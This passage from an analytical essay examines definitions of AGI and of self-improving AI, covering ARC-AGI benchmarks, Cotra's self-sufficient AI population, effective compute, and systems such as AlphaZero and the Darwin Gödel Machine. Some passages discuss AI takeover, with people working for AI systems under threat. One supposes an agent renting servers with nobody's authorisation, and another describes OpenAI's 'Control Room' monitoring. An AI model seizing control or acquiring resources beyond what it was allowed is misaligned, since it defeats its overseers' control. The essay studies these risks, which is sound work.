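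According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule is that a scaffold must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. An early experiment shows why the ban on custom scaffolds matters. With a scaffold that researchers had built for these games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The people who wrote the scaffold had supplied some of the intelligence, and it worked only where their ideas fit the game.

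Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different, because this adds no knowledge of the games, and human players also remember what they were just thinking. The higher scores therefore seem to describe more fairly what these systems can do. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard set-up. This problem doesn't arise with the employment test, since any employer would turn the settings on.

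With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, Astra learns the games more efficiently than people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

But the score counts only moves and ignores how much a system costs to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The score also ignores whatever a system practised before its first move. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for an older set of ARC puzzles without being told it, which suggests that the puzzles were well represented in its training. The designers of the new benchmark kept most games private and made them unlike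 the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but can't rule it out. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so it is hard to say what a fair starting point would be.

Chollet's measure and the employment test can give different results for the same system. Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but in Epoch's office it fell short of an employee's standard on every task. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas an office researcher has to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether a surprising result is a mistake. Conversely, Muehlhauser's Kludge AI with a program for every job on the list would pass the employment test but fail Chollet's, because it could learn nothing new.

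Chollet's approach has no final benchmark. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The benchmarks change, but the definition has stayed the same. Each benchmark samples the skills people can learn, and it becomes a weaker test once developers know what it looks like. So even a score of 100% can't establish that a system is AGI, though a low score can be strong evidence against it.

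### An AI population that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra, whose "virtual professional" is one of the job-based definitions, has since proposed a milestone that has little to do with employment. Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, as a set of AI systems, together with their machinery, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

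This would take an enormous range of abilities. Robots would have to repair power lines and data centres before the chips lost power. To grow, the population would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over time it would run out of easily obtained materials and have to invent substitutes, so it would need to do new science as well as existing jobs.

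Cotra's best argument for using a self-sufficient AI population as the milestone is that it is hard to interpret loosely. People can read "most cognitive tasks" in very different ways, and some were already calling Claude Opus 4.5 an AGI, although Cotra pointed out that it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. Nobody could have thought it would keep the power stations running. The milestone also reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. Cotra expects a self-sufficient population more likely than not within ten years, and guesses that many people who believe AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

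It is also closely connected to the danger Cotra studies, AI taking over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon fail, because nobody would be left to maintain their machines. But Cotra adds that AI systems might take control even before they are self-sufficient, while people still do essential physical work for them, willingly or under threat.

The employment test is harder than Cotra's milestone in some ways and easier in others. An AI population could sustain itself without humans and still fail Nilsson's test, because it would not need marriage counsellors, receptionists or home health aides. Machines could also pass Nilsson's test in trials without reaching Cotra's milestone, if there were too few robots in place to run the mines and power stations without people. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects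 companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work as soon as they can and wants the milestone to reveal who disagrees.

Nobody can run the test, because testers can give a machine a job for a month but can't remove humanity to see what happens. They could look at smaller versions, such as how long a chip factory runs with nobody on site, though the factory may still depend on a supplier with human staff. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and it's unclear how much the few remaining people matter.

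### The case against any threshold

Some computer scientists reject the search for a better definition because they think AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could mistake the explosion and the bomb affected the war within weeks. In their view, no level of AI ability stands out from those just below it, and the effects of AGI depend on what people do afterwards. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to connect it to its records, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, took decades for electricity. As AI spread, people would move into work that machines couldn't yet do.

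If this is right, nobody has a reason to act when a company announces that it has built AGI, and we could recognise AGI only in retrospect, by its effects. The same critics distinguish capability from power, because a system that could run a ministry has no authority over one until people grant it, and they can decide how much to grant.

The argument is persuasive about announcements of AGI. When OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the statement added nothing to what was already known about Astra. The argument also gives good reason to doubt that passing the employment test would lead to mass unemployment the following year. It is a weaker argument against testing, since someone who expects diffusion to take 20 years still needs to know when it starts.

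Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as an aim. They describe six "traps", which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- A shared word creates the illusion that researchers agree on what they are trying to build.
- Vague goals lead to bad science, because almost any result can look like progress if nobody has specified what would count as failure.
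- Decisions about what machines should be able to do involve political and ethical values, but researchers present them as purely technical.
- Incentives or luck can decide which goals researchers adopt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the definition in OpenAI's charter as an example, since it reduces social and scientific questions to economic value.
- The promise that a tool will be general lets developers put off deciding what it is for.
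- Talk of AGI makes it seem normal to exclude some communities and disciplines from setting the goals.

Their remedy is to pursue many specific goals and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. The employment test avoids the second trap fairly well, because a machine that can't do the jobs has clearly failed. It doesn't avoid the third, because counting only paid jobs is a judgement about which human activities matter.

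They are also sceptical of Chollet's benchmarks, which they suspect encourage people to chase high scores. In the 2026 contest, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, according to Faisal. The contest produced more than a ranking, because the winners had to do well on hidden puzzles and their solutions are open source, but that is still a lot of effort to spend on coloured-grid puzzles.

This case against AGI is strongest when AGI is treated as a goal, and the employment test was partly meant as one. A machine that can replace every worker is not obviously worth building just because we can test for it. The case is weaker when AGI is treated as a threshold for danger, because people need such a threshold to know when to act, and they can set one without aiming to reach it.

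Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political criticism in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who offer them, and that the promise of AGI helps technology companies attract public money and avoid accountability. They advise asking what social or political problem the speaker wants to cover up. This is sensible when a chip maker announces AGI and asks for more chips in the same post. But a speaker's motives don't settle whether a machine can do a job. If companies choose definitions that suit them, a test that outsiders write and run would help.

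### Why a threshold can matter before wide deployment

AI spreads slowly mainly where using it requires many people to cooperate. Doctors, patients and insurers all have to accept a hospital's new system, but someone with one capable model can break into the hospital's computers without anyone's consent. OpenAI therefore restricted GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities when it released the model. If it had waited to see how widely people used them, some of the damage would already have happened.

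A model can also matter inside the company that builds it, before any customer has it. HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI equates this level with giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer, compared with 2024. In response, OpenAI isolated its research environments more strictly and set up a "Control Room" that tracks research work and can stop a model's output. These precautions would make sense even if no customer bought the model.

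Cotra extends this reply in Planned Obsolescence, where she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, face few of the rules that slow medicine, and could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag behind. Her case is stronger for software than for mines and power stations, which take years to build whoever plans them. If she is even roughly right, the history of electricity in factories is a poor guide to adoption in the AI industry, which matters most for the pace of AI.

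These replies support having thresholds, but not necessarily one for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or financial systems. Either could be unable to do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list, so a government that waited for AGI before taking precautions might wait too long. This supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' view that specific targets are better than a single grand one.

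The employment test is useful for a different danger, in which a government or company replaces the people it depends on. A ruler whose officials might refuse an unlawful order could replace them with machines without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. The threshold that matters is whether machines can do those officials' jobs, and someone else has to test that before the ruler does. The fraction of jobs that machines can do gives a better warning than a pass, because machines that could do 95% of a ministry's jobs would be nearly as dangerous as machines that could do them all.

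## Self-improvement as distinct from gathering data or compute

A system that passes the employment test might do the same jobs for ten years without getting better at them. The worry about acceleration is about self-improvement, in which a system raises its own capabilities by changing how it works, not just by receiving more data or compute. In everyday usage, people apply "self-improving" more loosely to any program that gets better with use, such as an email filter that learns from each message its user marks as spam.

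### Five ways for a system to change

Suppose a company uses a program to read invoices and enter the amounts in its accounts. The program could change in several ways:

| Kind of change | What happens to the invoice program |
|---|---|
| Learning within a fixed design | It reads another million invoices and makes fewer mistakes, using the learning rule its programmers gave it. |
| Scaling up | The company trains a larger version on ten times as many chips. |
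| Self-modification | It rewrites its code so that rivals can't understand it, and reads invoices no better than before. |
| Self-improvement | It finds and adopts a better learning rule, and gets more out of the same invoices and chips. |
| Recursive self-improvement | The new rule also makes it better at finding learning rules, which helps with the next improvement. |

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Some computer viruses modify themselves to avoid detection, but this doesn't make them more capable. In ordinary self-improvement, which is also common, a program can generate variants of its own settings, test them against each other and keep the best. Such a program soon runs out of easy gains and rarely replaces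 its basic method with a more capable one. A recursively self-improving program could replace its whole method several times, and each new version would be better at designing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of such a program in 2015.

A program can improve itself repeatedly without being recursive in this sense. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler also makes the code faster. Programmers can run an optimising compiler on its own code. Yampolskiy suggests that this might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second time and soon nothing, because the faster compiler finds mostly the same improvements, only sooner.

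Learning is harder to separate from self-improvement. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary machine learning adjusts parameters within a fixed design, whereas true self-improvement requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own logic or learning rule. They therefore classify a 1959 draughts program that learned from its games as an advanced learning system, not a fully self-improving one. Their formal definition is broader. It treats an AI agent as a model plus a scaffold, and counts any lasting change to either as self-improvement if it comes from the agent's own activity, such as its test results or its criticism of its own answers. New parameters count even if a standard training program written by people calculates them. The narrower definition fits the worry about acceleration better, because a system that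 only follows the learning rule it was given will never find a better one.

Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), uses a stricter definition, which requires the AI to improve itself better than its human creators can. Such an AI generates its own training material and chooses its own learning algorithm, and its gains come from learning rather than hardware upgrades.

To test a claim of self-improvement, we need to compare the system before and after the change, with equal resources. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes keeping a frozen copy of the system as a control. In one example, the system's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 after it changes itself, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80 for unrelated reasons. The gain attributed to the change is (0.84 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.04. Testers then undo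 the change to check that the gain disappears. They also record how much of the work of proposing, making and checking the change the system did itself. If engineers did nearly all of it, the gain does not count as self-improvement.

The testers also have to choose the tasks in advance. As Yampolskiy points out, a change usually improves a system in some areas and makes it worse in others, so a new version might be better at chess and worse at poker.

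### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to put better methods and more chips on the same scale:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a better method reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method cuts that compute to a tenth, a developer who uses it gets the result that the old method would have given with ten times the compute.

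Suppose a model trained by a reference method with 10²⁴ operations scores 50 on some test, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points.

| | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁴ | 1 | 10²⁴ | 50 |
| Ten times the chips | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ | 60 |
| A method ten times better | 10²⁴ | 10 | 10²⁵ | 60 |
| Both | 10²⁵ | 10 | 10²⁶ | 70 |

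More chips and a better method each raise the score to 60. But only the better method can count as self-improvement, and only if the system, rather than human researchers, found it.

Outsiders who see only the score can't tell which change produced it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for why Anthropic's models improved unusually quickly in 2026. Anthropic may have used much more training compute than usual, since its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. Todd doubts the second explanation, but the difference matters because a company can't keep making unusually large jumps in compute, whereas faster research could lead to still faster research.

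Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that roughly agree, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every six to eight months. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, after limiting the comparison to open models to remove the effect of competition on prices and adjusting for cheaper hardware.

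Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares the training compute of leading models and estimates a yearly gain of about sixfold. The underlying 2025 paper, which has the same title, also estimated the gain for Meta's Llama models separately, at fivefold a year with a confidence interval from twofold to tenfold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a capability level falls after some model has reached it. Averaging across levels with subjective weights gives about sixtyfold a year.

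| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 6× | 15 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up with a known capability is easier than reaching it first, since developers know it is possible and can often learn from the leading model. The estimates are also harder to use here because of how they separate data from method. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, for example, counts better data along with better algorithms and training techniques. All of them also count better methods regardless of who found them, so they measure the whole field's progress rather than self-improvement.

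### The argument for leaving out data and compute

The case for counting only changes of method rests on three premises:

1. More data or compute can come from outside, without any insight on the system's part.
2. Physical and market limits restrict how much data and compute anyone can get.
3. A better method makes all later data and compute more useful.

If these are true, a system must have found a better way of working for a rise in its capability to show that it can drive its own progress.

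The premise about outside supply is the easiest to defend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company paid for any abilities those chips added to its models, and the models did not need to understand anything to gain them. Yampolskiy similarly argues that almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but doesn't become better at improving itself. To count as self-improving, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not just buy more of the kind it has.

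Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, likewise separates a system's speed from its ability to learn. Hall imagines a human-level AI running on computers that have become 1,000 times faster. It could read a book in one second and take a college course in ten minutes. The faster system would be enormously useful, but it still could not grasp any ideas that the original could never grasp.

Compute is also limited. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, to an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Three more years of growth at that pace would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year. The supply of good human-written text is limited too. Methods also have limits, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The more important difference is that a company can use a new method on every chip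 it owns for almost nothing, whereas to double its chips it has to buy as many again.

Better methods make later resources more useful, but that doesn't distinguish methods from compute. The formula for effective compute multiplies the two, so having ten times as many chips increases the benefit of every later method, just as a tenfold better method makes every later chip as useful as ten.

The best reason for not counting gathering data or compute as self-improvement is that these resources can come from outside. The points about limits and later benefits help explain why better methods matter, but they don't explain why buying chips isn't self-improvement.

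### Objections to the exclusion

One objection is that better methods and more compute are not really independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many improvements to language models and found that most were small and together gave less than a tenfold gain. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain that the paper reconstructed for 2023 levels of compute, counting each tenfold improvement equally. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both changes helped more as compute increased.

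Suppose a new method is three times as efficient as the old one on a small computer and thirty times as efficient on a very large one. A company that uses the new method and moves from the small computer to the large one will see its efficiency relative to the old method rise tenfold without changing its algorithm. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers may have mistaken the growing advantage of one old improvement for a steady flow of new ones. Without more compute, the apparent progress would have been much smaller. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this in detail.

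Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) therefore models algorithmic progress as a result of the compute spent on experiments. If this is right, a system with a fixed supply of chips would find better methods more slowly than one whose supply kept growing.

This objection weakens the idea that a system could improve itself indefinitely on the chips it already has. The distinction remains, because testers can still compare the old and new methods on the same amount of compute. They have to state that amount, since the improvement may be threefold at one scale and thirtyfold at another.

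Another objection is that an AI might get its own chips. Yampolskiy mentions Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to try to improve itself, because it could not compete with a company like Intel. An AI that did this would cause its own rise in capability, but it would be using abilities it already had, and another customer with the same money could buy the same chips. The purchase therefore wouldn't show that the AI can find a better way of working, though it may show that the AI is good at business.

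Designing a chip is different, because the design requires insight. The formula for effective compute doesn't capture this difference, since it counts a faster chip as more physical compute no matter who designed it. The AI's new chip makes no difference if testers fix the number of operations, but it counts as a gain if they fix the budget in dollars, because the same money now pays for more operations. Fixing the budget in dollars seems better here, because the AI has invented something that makes its resources go further. The important distinction would then be whether the AI invented the improvement or bought it, rather than whether the improvement is in software or hardware.

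Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, rejects the exclusion altogether. Turchin divides self-improvement into levels:

- Hardware includes faster processors, specialised chips and simply more computers.
- Learning includes gathering data, training and running experiments.
- Code ranges from fixing bugs to replacing the system's main method of thinking.
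- Goals include the intermediate aims that a system adopts on the way to its final one.

An AI could also gain from acquiring resources such as money, energy and allies, or from changing the number of AIs at work. Turchin says the simplest way for an AI to improve itself is to get more or better hardware, and that more computers alone might multiply its resources by 100 to 1,000.

Turchin has a good reason for including all of this. Returns fall at every level, but gains at different levels can multiply, so an AI with about 30 sublevels to improve might become mildly superintelligent without any recursion. For example, ten separate doublings would make a system about 1,000 times more effective, and someone trying to control it would face the same problem even if half of those doublings came from purchases.

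That makes the list useful for understanding how an AI could become powerful, but less useful as a definition of self-improving AI, because almost any program that can spend money could meet it. Different routes also call for different precautions. A government could limit purchases of computing power by monitoring sales of chips and cloud services, but this would not stop a system that found a better training rule on the chips it already had.

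### Three feedback loops

The exclusion has a drawback, which is clearest in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought. The paper describes three feedback loops through which AI could lead to more capable AI. The table gives the main delay in each loop and the paper's estimate of how much the loop could multiply effective compute before it reached physical limits.

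| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, training data and ways to use a model | About 3 months to train a new model | 10¹³ |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | A further 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | A further 10⁵ |

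The estimates are speculative, especially for software, because nobody knows how efficient the best possible algorithm would be. Davidson and colleagues add that chip production could grow by another nine orders of magnitude if AI captured all the sun's energy from space.

A definition that counted only software would leave out 11 of the 24 orders of magnitude in the table. If it also counted chips that the AI designed, as I have suggested, it would still leave out the five from chip production.

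Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold rise in effective compute with a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so those five orders of magnitude from chip production on Earth could add nearly two more such jumps. The expansion is also self-reinforcing, because robots that build chip factories make it possible to run more AI, which can direct more robots. Anyone who worries about AI growing beyond human control should therefore watch for this kind of expansion too, even though it doesn't require better AI methods. It would at least be easier to notice than a new algorithm, since factories are large and take years to build.

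### Self-play and self-written training data

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look further ahead. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the final results. The improved network then guided the search in the next batch.

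Turchin cites AlphaZero as proof that learning alone, without recursion, can take a system past the best humans within hours. It seems right to classify AlphaZero as learning without recursion. It produced its own data, but DeepMind had fixed the design of the network, the search and the training rule. Training made it far better at chess, but no better at designing programs that learn chess. It would still count as self-improvement under the formal definition by Ren and colleagues, because its own games permanently changed its parameters. Turchin also concedes that learning and reprogramming are similar in a neural network, because the parameters determine much of what code determines in an ordinary program. Classifying AlphaZero as learning alone therefore depends on taking "how it works" to mean the design and the training rule, rather than every number inside the network.

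A language model that writes its own training text has a problem that AlphaZero did not have, because text has no final score. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show what happens if a new model only learns to imitate the old one. Let *Q* be the probabilities that the old model gives to different texts, and *R* those of the new model. The average training loss is

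*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

*H*(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, and training the new model doesn't change it. *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how much the new model differs from the old one. It is never negative and is zero when the two are identical. The best possible result of this training is therefore an exact copy of the old model.

In practice the copy may be worse, because the new model is trained on a limited sample, which can miss rare kinds of text. In a simple case where each generation copies the frequencies in *N* samples from the one before, average diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each time. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity would be left after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

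Outside evidence can prevent this, even if its share of each update falls over time. Suppose real data make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. In a version of the model that ignores sampling errors, the original error falls to a tenth after nine updates and eventually disappears. If the shares fall faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, half the original error remains forever.

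The evidence can come from sources other than human-written text. The rules of chess determine who won, a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and a clock measures how fast a program runs. A system can generate nearly all its own material and still improve if an independent check determines which attempts succeeded. Zenil and colleagues think the difficult case is broad self-improvement, in which the system must also improve how it evaluates itself. A system that sets its own tasks and grades its own answers may learn only to produce answers that fit its existing judgments.

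Earlier programs ran into this problem. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could invent and revise its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Hall writes that EURISKO and its predecessor, AM, worked well at first and then "ran out of steam". Failures like these led some researchers to use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit.

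A model can get more out of a fixed collection of real documents by writing new ones. Yang describes a method in which a program finds pairs of related documents in the training collection, and a model learns to write one document of each pair from the other. That model then writes many new documents, and a model trains on these together with the originals. Yang compared this method with repeating the original documents, using the same amount of compute, and with an ideal case in which the model had up to 20 times as many different real documents. On question-answering tests, the method achieved about 43% of the ideal case's improvement over repetition for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 58% for one with 6 billion.

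This is consistent with the result about imitation. The real documents stayed in the training set, and the model learned from the connections between them, which ordinary training had not fully used. No stronger model supplied knowledge, whereas in another of Yang's experiments GPT-4 wrote the training text for a weaker model.

The gain came from the same documents and the same compute, so it is an improvement in method and not just more data. But it is not self-improvement, because Yang and colleagues invented the method and the model only carried it out. It would have been self-improvement if the model had come up with the method.

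### Systems that rewrite code

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one of the main calculations in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

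This is closer to self-improvement than AlphaZero's play. The AI system found a change that let the chips do the same work in less time, though people had chosen the problem and written the tests. Faster training helps later Gemini models but not the ones already inside AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve improved itself only if building a successor counts as self-improvement. The gain was also small. It would take about 230 successive savings of 1% to make training ten times as fast.

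The most ambitious design for a self-rewriting program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. As Ren and colleagues explain, it could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change would increase its expected future reward. The proof would also have to account for every later change the machine might make. This rules out harmful changes in theory, but nobody can produce such a proof for most useful changes to a complicated program.

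The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, tests changes to itself by experiment instead of proving that they help. It begins with a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold. The agent edits its own scaffold's code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including some that are not the best so far, and any of them can produce further versions. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model stayed the same.

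This is the clearest example of self-improvement among these cases, because the agent changed how it worked and wrote the changes itself. Some versions learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best, which uses more compute per task, so a fair test would give the original agent the same compute. Better coding skill also helped the agent edit itself, since agents improved less when the original version had to make all the edits. But the recursion was limited, because the agent could not change its language model or the procedure for choosing which versions to build on.

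### Rented servers and extra copies

Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's bank account rents ten times as many servers and finishes its work sooner. The agent has not improved itself, because its algorithmic efficiency is the same as before. If it also writes a better program for dividing the work between the servers, the gain from that program does count as self-improvement. The rental could still be alarming, particularly if nobody had authorised it, but the right response would be to control the agent's spending and access.

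Running more copies of an AI is usually the same kind of change as gathering more data or compute. Davidson and colleagues compare extra copies of an AI researcher to hiring more researchers. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas at once, but each copy is no better at research than the original. Turchin expects the benefit to grow only logarithmically, so each doubling would add about the same amount. On that assumption, going from one copy to about 1,000 would bring ten times the benefit of going from one copy to two.

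However, a group can sometimes do things that none of its members could do alone. Hall's strongest argument that unlimited learning is possible is that the scientific community keeps learning even though individual scientists get stuck in their ways and die. Copies that criticised one another's work might likewise solve problems that a single copy never would, even with more time.

Chojecki's scale includes a test that can separate better organisation from extra resources. Testers give one agent and a team of agents the same tasks, tools and total budget. If the single agent scores 0.6 out of 1 and the team scores 0.8, the team has achieved half of the remaining possible improvement ((0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5). The extra 0.2 can't come from more compute, because the team had no more than the single agent. If the AI worked out how to organise the team, it has improved itself.

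## Whether building a successor counts as a system's own capability

In much of AI development, one system improves a different one, as in AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini.

Suppose system A cannot read eighteenth-century handwriting but can train a new system, B, that reads it well. Is reading the handwriting one of A's capabilities, and has A improved itself? The definition of self-improving AGI counts building successors, so it implies that A has improved itself. That needs a defence, because A itself still cannot read the handwriting.

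### A rewritten system or a new one

On the narrow view, only a system that rewrites itself is self-improving. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the "hard" kind, in which an AI makes a new version of itself that has exactly the same memories and goals but needs less compute or data. The post's example, which its author calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps one type of component in its own network for another and somehow keeps everything it knows. In the "easy" kind, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be an example.

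In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for both an AI that improves its own files and one that is "building an entirely new AI system". This fits Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, in which no machine has to alter itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

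Ord and Anthropic agree that a successor counts, but they disagree about how much of the work the AI has to do. Ord includes cases where people still do almost all of it and cases where the gains soon taper off. By that standard, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems write code for new AI systems and have found faster ways to do some of the arithmetic involved. Anthropic requires full autonomy and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet", mainly because people are still much better at choosing goals. Anyone who claims that an AI is improving itself should therefore say how much of the work people do and what counts as "itself".

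Even researchers whose wording sounds narrow tend to count building a successor as self-improvement. Ren and colleagues call self-improvement "inherently self-referential", but they trace the idea to Good's machines that design other machines. They trace the first concrete methods to Schmidhuber's 1987 framework, in which a system generates modified descendants of itself and evaluates them.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a criterion that does not depend on whether a successor is the same system. The criterion is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. A system that evolves better solutions under fixed rules does not qualify. An agent that rewrites itself and then takes part in the next round comes closer, though people may still have fixed the rules for proposing and judging changes. The Hyperagents project goes further,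 because it improves both an agent that does tasks and a second agent that improves the first. By this criterion, the handwriting reader would not count as recursive improvement, because reading parish registers does not help anyone build AI. A successor that took over A's research would count.

### Why successors should count

The argument for the inclusive view begins with the fact that developers change a modern model by training it. They may adjust its parameters for an hour, continue its training for a month, or start again from random parameters with a better design. No technical fact determines when the result is a "new model" rather than a "new version". Product names don't help, since a company can give a lightly retrained model a new number or keep the old name for a very different one.

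The same difficulty arises when a program rewrites its own code. Yampolskiy asks what "self" refers to once recursive improvement has replaced most of the code, and suggests the term "Recursive Source-code Improvement" to avoid the question. Such a program tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the original's goals.

Suppose A replaces its own code over 100 edits, until none of the original is left. Meanwhile, another copy of A writes the same final program in a separate folder and starts it. The two finished programs are identical, so no test could tell them apart, but on the narrow view the first copy has improved itself while the second has only built something. In the second case, the old A still exists and could switch the new program off, which matters for control but doesn't affect how capable the new program is.

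A defender of the narrow view can reply that a system remains the same one as long as it keeps its memories and goals. The forum author gave this answer when a commenter asked how a new version differs from a successor. This criterion is more principled than counting changed parameters. Yampolskiy raises a related possibility, that a few parts of a program, such as its encoded goals or the module that checks each change, might have to stay the same in every generation, like stretches of DNA that many related species share. But nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its parameters, so testers could not apply the memories-and-goals criterion with confidence. It might also count some successors as the same system, since A could train B from scratch and give it all of A's records and goals.

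Risk is a further reason to count successors. Patients suffer the same harm whether an AI breaks into a hospital's computers itself or trains a specialised model to do it. A developer who tested only the AI's own hacking skills, and not what it could build in a week, would underestimate the danger.

Building successors is also the most likely route to rapid improvement. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, and a separate training program has to change them. Companies already use each generation of models to help develop the next. The forum post calls replacing the remaining human researchers "a straightforward extension of the current situation". Its author would not be surprised if neural networks could never manage the hard kind of self-improvement. Anthropic expects a similar route, in which agents become able to build and train models, and Claude improves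 later versions of Claude. A definition that left out successors would still cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edited its own scaffold, but it would exclude what the leading companies are working towards.

These are good reasons to count successors in a definition meant for judging danger, but weaker reasons to call the process *self*-improvement. Someone who reserved that term for the hard kind would only need another term for the rest.

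### A definition with a budget

The following definition is an illustration, not a standard one, but it makes the inclusive view exact:

> A task is within A's capability for a given budget if A can get the task done within that budget, counting the resources used to build any helpers.

The budget can limit several things at once. In Majumdar's formal account of AGI, for example, it has separate limits on compute, memory, samples, time and the use of outside tools.

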